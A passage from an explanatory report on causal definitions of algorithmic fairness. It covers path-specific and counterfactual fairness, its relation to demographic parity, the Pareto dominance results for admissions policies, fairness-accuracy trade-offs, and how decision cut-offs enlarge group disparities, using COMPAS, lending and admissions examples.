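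The compromise can fail badly, as in the red car example. Training with race gave the correct formula, 3X − 6A. If the insurer then replaces A with its average of 0.5 for everyone, the prediction becomes 3X − 3. Two equally aggressive drivers from different groups, whose preferences for red cars differ by 2, then receive predictions 6 units apart, compared with 3 units when the insurer left race out altogether.

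An organization that may not use A in its decisions can still discard every feature that A affects, but the resulting predictor may be little better than guessing, as it was on the German credit data. Under a law that forbids the use of A, the strictest causal definition of fairness is therefore also the hardest to satisfy with an accurate predictor.

### How much influence a permitted path should have

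Most path-specific methods require the effect along an unacceptable path to be zero and place no limit on the others. An employer could then accept the path through career breaks and penalize them ten times as heavily as their effect on work would justify. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a rule for both kinds of path:

- Along a forbidden path, A has no effect on the prediction Ŷ.
- Along a permitted path, A has the same effect on Ŷ as it has on the actual outcome Y.

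The lending example illustrates the rule if the numbers stay the same but Y = 1 now means that a borrower defaults. The gap between the two ethnic groups is 26.4 percentage points, of which 10.0 are direct, 6.0 run through temporary jobs and 10.4 come from the difference in age.

| Influences that the lender accepts | Gap in predicted default rates |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Jobs | 6.0 points |
| Age | 10.4 points |
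| Jobs and age | 16.4 points |
| All, including the direct effect | 26.4 points |

The first row corresponds to demographic parity, under which predictions contain no information about A. The last row corresponds to predictive parity, under which predictions capture all the information A contains about Y. No predictor can satisfy both unless A and Y are unrelated.

Plečko and Bareinboim examine the conflict by splitting any violation of predictive parity into two terms. One is the effect of A on Y among people with the same prediction, which the designer cannot change. The other depends on the predictor and has to cancel the first. In the linear model from mediation analysis, where β is the direct effect and αγ the indirect effect, an accurate predictor gives

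(β + αγ) − (β + αγ) = 0

so predictive parity holds because the predictor reproduces the whole effect of A. They conclude that the two criteria are the ends of a scale and that the choice of acceptable paths determines a point on it. This clarifies the conflict but does not remove it. Someone who wants both criteria still can't have them, and a lender that chooses a row in the middle of the table satisfies neither.

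They applied the rule to COMPAS risk scores in Broward County. They supposed that a court allowed differences due to age and sex but forbade the direct effect of race and its indirect effect through criminal records. The table gives contributions to the gap between nonwhite and white defendants, in percentage points.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reoffending | −0.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
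| COMPAS predictions | 6.0 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Corrected predictions | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on the first two columns, and the corrected predictor passes all three, allowing for sampling error. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so its direct effect of 6 points must come from something the dataset omits, such as defendants' answers to other questions. If the court had accepted the path through criminal records, COMPAS would have needed to match the 5.1 points in the actual outcomes. Its effect along that path is 7.7 points, which suggests that it exaggerates that influence, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

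A predictor that is accurate along an acceptable path can still repeat errors in the record of Y. Reoffending is recorded here only when the authorities catch someone, so a predictor can reproduce the effect of unequal policing and still satisfy the rule. In the career break example, the rule would allow a gap of 2.4 points if Y is the supervisors' ratings, but only 0.8 if Y is actual output.

In May 2026, Edström and colleagues published a method for training neural networks based on the proposal. They train an ordinary predictor, then adjust it with two penalties. One grows with the predictor's response to A along forbidden paths, and the other grows as its response along acceptable paths departs from the ordinary predictor's. The second penalty discourages the network from shifting A's influence onto correlated features, as happened in the regression of pay on experience alone. In simulations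 where the causes added up, a version without this penalty predicted the recorded outcome better but misrepresented the acceptable influences. Where the causes multiplied one another, the full method predicted better but retained more of the forbidden influence.

They also proved that when the direct path is forbidden, a predictor can meet both requirements only if A and the acceptable mediator do not interact. For the firm that pays men $2,000 for each year of experience and women $1,000, a predictor that ignores sex must use one rate for everyone, so it cannot match both rates. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that a suitable predictor exists for every list of acceptable paths, but their rule concerns average effects, and a single rate can give the right average while being wrong for individual men or women.

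Turning a score into a decision can enlarge a disparity between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men. An accurate model gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. They therefore distinguish weak business necessity, under which a cut-off may not enlarge an acceptable effect, from strong business necessity, under which it may, and a regulator would have to specify which standard applies.

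### Who should draw up the list

Plečko and Bareinboim expect societal consensus and legal requirements to settle which paths are acceptable. Tschantz leaves comparable questions to experts in the field, democratic processes or public opinion. Neither answer offers developers much guidance at present. The federal position on arrest records changed in a single vote, and courts usually rule on a practice only after it has affected people.

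Leaving the choice to the organization that uses the predictor is worse, because the organization benefits from allowing any path that improves its predictions. It can supply evidence about relevance, such as how much a career break reduces output. But it has no special authority on whether past discrimination should count, and it is a poor judge of its own responsibility. A regulator or court could reasonably require it to publish the paths it allows, with a reason for each, so that the people affected can challenge individual reasons instead of the whole model.

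Public opinion offers some guidance. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about the kinds of information that COMPAS uses. Participants judged whether each kind was fair to use and rated it on eight properties, including its relevance, whether people can control it and whether membership in a protected group affects it. These ratings predicted a person's judgment of fairness with more than 85 percent accuracy, so other people's reasons are close to those that philosophers and courts give. But participants often disagreed about what was fair. They also judged each feature as a whole, so the survey cannot show whether someone who objects to using prior arrests would accept the part of the record that reflects offending and reject the part that reflects policing.

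## What the criteria do to decisions, and at what cost

Whoever chooses which causal paths are acceptable also needs to know how that choice will change decisions. A college that adopts counterfactual fairness may admit different students or predict grades less accurately. It may also find that a much simpler rule would have given the same result.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

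Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. If they are right, organizations could skip the causal model and check demographic parity instead, simply by comparing the groups' predictions.

Half of the argument runs from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, averaging the definition over everyone with A = a gives

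P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a*) = y | A = a)

The left side is the distribution of actual predictions in the group with A = a. If the predictions people would receive under a* are independent of their actual group, the right side is the distribution of actual predictions in the group with A = a*, so the two groups have the same distribution of predictions.

That assumption is a form of ignorability. Rosenblatt and Witter derive it from the premise that the unobserved factors behind the predictions are independent of A. Ignorability fails for the lender whose customers in one ethnic group are younger because of when their families immigrated. If the lender accepts only people aged 30 or over, its rule is counterfactually fair, since ethnicity does not affect age, but it accepts 70 percent of the older group and 30 percent of the younger one.

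For the other half, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as each person's unobserved factor. A new predictor then returns that factor. Because the factor is independent of A, changing A does not affect it in this model, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that this works only because they choose the causal model to suit the predictor.

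Ricardo Silva, one of the authors of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejected both halves as general claims. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), he objects that calling a number an unobserved factor does not make it a real cause of anything. One of his counterexamples gives each person two potential scores, X(0) and X(1), which follow a bell curve in the population and have a correlation of ρ. The predictor measures how far a person's score is from the average for their own group:

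Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

where μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Suppose a college admits everyone with an above-average prediction, and consider an applicant with A = 0 who scored one standard deviation above the average. The chance that the same applicant would have got in with A = 1 depends on ρ:

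| Correlation between the two potential scores | Chance of admission with A = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 50% |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if the two scores have a correlation of 1. As in the coin-flip problem, but here with continuous scores, no data can reveal the correlation, because each person has only one of the two scores.

Demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness if the causal assumptions are strong enough. In the earlier college example, X = 70 − 8A + U, with U distributed alike in both groups. A linear predictor λ₁A + λ₂X satisfies demographic parity only if λ₁ = 8λ₂. This amounts to adding 8 points to the scores of applicants with A = 1, which is the counterfactually fair rule. But the result depends on the equation and on the predictor being linear. If U is symmetric around zero, a college could satisfy demographic parity by rating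 applicants at 70 + U when A = 0 and 70 − U when A = 1, even though this ranks the applicants with A = 1 from weakest to strongest.

Silva is right about the definitions, but Rosenblatt and Witter's construction is still a useful warning to regulators. If an organization is allowed to invent its causal model after building its predictor, it can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity pass as counterfactually fair. A regulator would need to see a justified causal model first.

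### The benchmark results

On the law school data, Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the three levels of Kusner and colleagues' method with two simple corrections. One correction, normal rescaling, finds how many standard deviations a student's predicted grade is from their group's average, and assigns the grade that is equally many standard deviations from the whole population's average. The other, rank matching, does the same with percentiles. A very small p-value is strong evidence that predictions differ between groups.

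| Method | RMSE | p-value for equal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.881 | Below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | Below 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Normal rescaling | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Rank matching | 0.921 | 0.998 |

They concluded that the simple corrections outperform all three levels, but Level 3 had a lower error than either correction. Level 3 failed demographic parity because its residuals depended on race and sex, although the causal model assumes they are independent. Their "Level 1" drops only race and sex from the inputs, whereas Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 also drops everything that race and sex affect.

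The simple corrections beat Level 2's accuracy by about 2 percent. Because they are counterfactually fair only under the invented causal model, this result shows that demographic parity reduced accuracy less than Level 2 did on these data, but not that the two are the same.

Rosenblatt and Witter also ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men by predicted grade. The simple corrections kept the unconstrained model's order, while Levels 2 and 3 changed it considerably. Rosenblatt and Witter think a fair method should keep the order within each group, so that people can understand and trust it. Silva replies that the order was never reliable, because even an ordinary regression ranks these students very differently from their actual grades. Keeping the order also assumes that unfairness never changes anyone's position within a group. If only some of these men had attended bad schools, correcting for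 that should move those men up.

### When a group comparison is enough

The right group criterion to substitute for counterfactual fairness depends on how the data were generated. Anthis and Veitch (2023) matched three common situations to three criteria in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*.

| Situation | Criterion equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
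|---|---|
| Measurement error | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | Calibration |

Selection on the outcome would occur if a lender's records included every borrower who defaulted but only some who repaid. Selection on the features would occur if a college had records only for people whose scores were high enough to apply. Calibration here corresponds to predictive parity in earlier sections.

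These results could make audits much easier, since auditors can check group criteria using only observed data. But an auditor has to know which situation applies, and the same predictor may pass one criterion and fail another. The equivalences also require assumptions that rule out cases like the coin flips, where one predictor satisfied demographic parity under both models but counterfactual fairness under only one.

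### Policies that every party would trade for another

Another objection concerns the decisions that the causal criteria produce, even if the criteria are distinct. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studies admissions to a college with a limited number of places. An admissions policy assigns each applicant a probability of admission based on their observed features. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that every interested party prefers.

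They proved that policies satisfying any of several causal criteria are almost always dominated in this sense. The criteria include counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. They also include two criteria about the effects of the decision itself:

- Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
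- Conditional principal fairness requires equal rates among similar applicants who share the same pair of outcomes, one if admitted and one if rejected.

The theorem assumes that the parties agree on whether admitting any applicant is worthwhile and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about how to weigh one group against another. It also assumes that the value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly across the population, without large clusters of ties. "Almost always" is used in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions are as rare as a dart landing on the exact center of a board.

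The reasoning is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalized odds. An undominated policy must have a single cut-off in each group, because otherwise the college could replace a lower-ranked applicant with a higher-ranked one from the same group, and every party would approve. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. The college therefore has only one number to adjust, and could only by coincidence satisfy both of the criterion's equations, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not.

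The theorem does not always apply to a less demanding criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, which requires only that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated be the same in each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues showed that this criterion also leads to dominated policies in some common cases, such as their admissions example, where the group the college wants to help has a lower average graduation rate.

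### The admissions simulation

Their simulation has 100,000 applicants, a third of them from an underrepresented racial group (A = 1), and places for half. Race affects educational opportunity (E), which affects academic preparation (M), and both affect a test score (T):

E = 1 − A + U_E

M = E + U_M

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U_T

The U terms are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. An admitted student graduates with probability σ(M), where σ is the function from the earlier example of two worlds with the same data. A rejected applicant graduates from another college with probability σ(M − 0.5). The college sees only race and the test score. Every party values graduation and gives some weight, possibly zero, to admitting members of the underrepresented group.

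Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the best policy under each criterion, and each was dominated by another policy. Under counterfactual fairness, the only policy that filled the places was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50 percent chance. The lottery was also the only such policy when they prohibited only the effect of race through opportunity and the test score.

The lottery gives about 16,700 of the 50,000 places to the underrepresented group. If the college instead admitted the half of each group most likely to graduate, it would admit as many students from each group as the lottery does and have more graduates. It could then move a few places to the underrepresented group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

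Counterfactual fairness leads to a lottery here because no one knows exactly what score an applicant would have had as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the highest probability of admission, the criterion requires that probability to equal the average probability over all the scores they might have had in the other group. If every score is possible, the average can equal the maximum only if every score in the other group has that maximum probability. Everyone in the first group must then have the same probability, because theirs must also equal an average over the other group's scores.

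The college could still use features that race does not affect. For example, if it also knew applicants' ages, and race had no connection with age, it could admit people by age alone, but that would be little or no improvement.

An important exception arises when race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. Each applicant's counterfactual score is then known exactly, and the college can set cut-offs that differ by that amount, which is the earlier rule of adding 8 points. The dominance theorem does not cover this rule either, because it requires applicants' values under different races to vary more freely than a constant shift allows. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider constant shifts unrealistic, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

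Supporters of counterfactual fairness must therefore either assume a constant shift, which no data can confirm, or admit that the effect varies unpredictably. Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 models typically assume a constant shift. If the effect varies unpredictably, the criterion may prevent the college from using test scores at all. Constraints on average effects, like Nabi and Shpitser's, avoid the lottery, but the resulting policies are usually still dominated.

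### What the parties value

The theorem covers only parties who judge a policy by whom it admits and whether they graduate. Someone might also care whether the college rejected an applicant because of a disadvantage that race caused, and be willing to accept fewer graduates to prevent such rejections. That person would keep the counterfactually fair policy, so the parties would no longer all prefer the alternative.

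Even people who care only about results may rank applicants differently. In the simulation, the parties count degrees earned by admitted students, but a party could reasonably count the additional degrees that admission produces instead. Admission raises the chance of graduating from 92 to 95 percent for an applicant with M = 3, and from 38 to 50 percent for an applicant with M = 0, the average in the underrepresented group. A party who wants the most graduates on campus would prefer the first applicant, while one who wants the most graduates in society would prefer the second, so the theorem's assumption about rankings would fail.

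Nilforoshan and colleagues favor choosing the policy with the best expected outcomes and including diversity among those outcomes. This still requires causal reasoning, because the college has to predict the effects of its decisions, and agreement on which outcomes are good. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) defend consequentialism, roughly the view that only outcomes matter, as a basis for criticizing fairness definitions. But they concede that it may not provide a practical way to choose, because of uncertainty, subjective values and the difficulty of adding up different people's interests.

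Silva instead argues that no one should expect counterfactual fairness to produce ideal decisions. In his view, it determines which information a prediction may use. A college can predict first-year grades fairly and then allocate places by a separate rule, such as a minimum number of students from poor families. This is a sensible way to organize admissions, but it weakens the guarantee. If the allocation rule responds to race or its effects, the final decision, which applicants care about, may not be counterfactually fair.

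None of these replies justifies the lottery. A supporter of the criterion would have to tell applicants from the underrepresented group that the college could have admitted and graduated more of them but chose not to on principle.

### The accuracy cost of each effect

How much accuracy an organization loses depends on which effects it removes. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) trained a neural network for each combination of direct, indirect and spurious effects. Each network had to remove the effects in its combination and keep the others the same size as in the actual outcome. The researchers then measured how much removing each effect increased the error. Because the increase depends on which effects have already been removed, they averaged it over all six possible orders of removal.

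The table shows their results for COMPAS, where the protected attribute is race, and for a dataset of credit card customers, where it is sex. AUC is the measure of ranking accuracy used earlier.

| Dataset | Effect removed | Loss of AUC | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Direct | Negligible | Not stated |
| COMPAS | Indirect | About 12% | 5 points |
| COMPAS | Spurious | About 6% | 3 points |
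| Credit | Direct | Not distinguishable from zero | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Credit | Indirect | About 5% | 1.5 points |
| Credit | Spurious | Not distinguishable from zero | Not distinguishable from zero |

On COMPAS, removing the spurious effect closed slightly more of the gap per unit of accuracy lost than removing the indirect effect did, but the ratios, about 0.5 and 0.4, are too close to base a policy on. On the census data about government employees, removing the indirect effect of sex on salary reduced accuracy the most, and removing the direct effect closed the gap most per unit of accuracy lost.

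Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Some earlier researchers found little or no conflict, but they often studied equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies automatically. If the protected attribute A affects the outcome, a perfect predictor violates a ban on the effects of A.

Removing the indirect effect loses a lot of accuracy, partly because mediators carry information unrelated to A. The earlier pay example shows this. In that example, women average two fewer years of experience than men, each year is worth $2,000, and women also face a direct penalty of $3,000. As before, half the people are women and experience has a variance of 1 within each sex. Suppose also that nothing else affects pay.

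| Linear formula for predicting pay | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Uses experience and sex | $0 |
| No direct effect | $1,500 |
| No total effect | $3,500 |
| No direct effect and no indirect effect | About $4,030 |

The formula can remove the total effect by crediting women with the two missing years, and still distinguish between more and less experienced women. If the direct and indirect effects must each be zero, a linear formula cannot use experience at all. Counterfactual fairness requires only the total effect to be zero, so in this example it discards less information than removing each effect separately.

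It is also strange to call the $1,500 error a cost, since it exists only because the formula leaves out the firm's penalty for being a woman. If the firm abolished the penalty, the formula with no direct effect would be $1,500 too low for everyone, and adding $1,500 to its constant would make it exactly right. The original formula would be right for men but $3,000 too low for every woman. Anthis and Veitch make the more general point that, under plausible conditions, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one for a population without the bias.

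But sometimes the disadvantage persists after the decision, and the error can then harm the people the criterion favors. Silva considers a business owner whose neighbors are prejudiced against their ethnic group. A counterfactually fair lender would disregard the effect of this prejudice, yet the business would still be more likely to fail and leave its owner in debt. A student admitted on the same principle may face the same obstacles in college as before. Silva proposes spreading the risk, for example by using public funds to cover some of the losses on such loans, or by making it easy for struggling students to transfer.

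### From a score to a decision

A lender or court usually has to turn a score into a yes or no, and this step can change a disparity even if the score is accurate. In the earlier example from *Mind the Gap*, a cut-off of 0.5 turned scores of 0.49 for women and 0.51 for men into a gap of 100 points. Plečko and Bareinboim analyze such cases by calculating how far the cut-off moves each person. If S is the score and D the decision, 0 or 1, then

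D = S + (D − S)

so the gap in decisions is the gap in scores plus the gap in D − S. For women D − S is −0.49 and for men +0.49, which accounts for 98 of the 100 points. The same calculation works separately for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They proved that, under the standard fairness model, the effects of A on the best possible score match its effects on the actual outcome. Anything in the D − S part therefore comes from the cut-off.

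The lending example shows how sensitive this can be. Let Y = 1 mean default, and let the lender know each applicant's exact risk:

S = 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.2C + 0.3M

where C = 1 means being under 30 and M = 1 means having a temporary job. The table gives contributions to the gap between the two ethnic groups, in percentage points, taking the steps in the same order as before.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total gap |
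|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 10.0 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Refusals, if the cut-off is 50% | 21 | 20 | 8 | 49 |
| Refusals, if the cut-off is 55% | 0 | 6 | 28 | 34 |

With a cut-off of 50 percent, the lender refuses older temporary workers with A = 1, whose risk is exactly 50 percent, but accepts those with A = 0, whose risk is 40 percent. If the cut-off rises to 55 percent, the lender accepts both groups and the direct effect disappears, although the lender still uses ethnicity to calculate the score. Most of the remaining gap then comes from age. If a regulator accepted the effect through temporary jobs but did not allow the cut-off to enlarge it, the lender would pass at 55 percent and fail at 50.

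Plečko and Bareinboim found such effects in real data. On COMPAS, a 50 percent cut-off contributed noticeably to the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race. They also used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to study a hypothetical policy that reserved the most acute care for the half of patients at highest risk. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to get this care, while the indirect and spurious effects made them more likely. The cut-off added to all three effects. Its contribution to the direct effect was large for only a small minority of patients, so an average could easily hide it.

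They warn that a score can lose demographic parity when someone applies a cut-off. This can happen if the groups' scores have only the same average. If the whole distributions match, as the usual definition requires, every cut-off selects the same share of each group. Counterfactual fairness also compares whole distributions, so it still holds after a fixed cut-off. Methods that limit only average effects don't guarantee this, so an organization that uses them has to test the decisions as well as the scores.

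A lender could avoid the distortion by refusing each applicant with a probability equal to their risk. The gap in refusals would then be 26.4 points, divided exactly as in the first row of the table. But the lender would refuse a tenth of its safest applicants and lend to three in ten of its riskiest.
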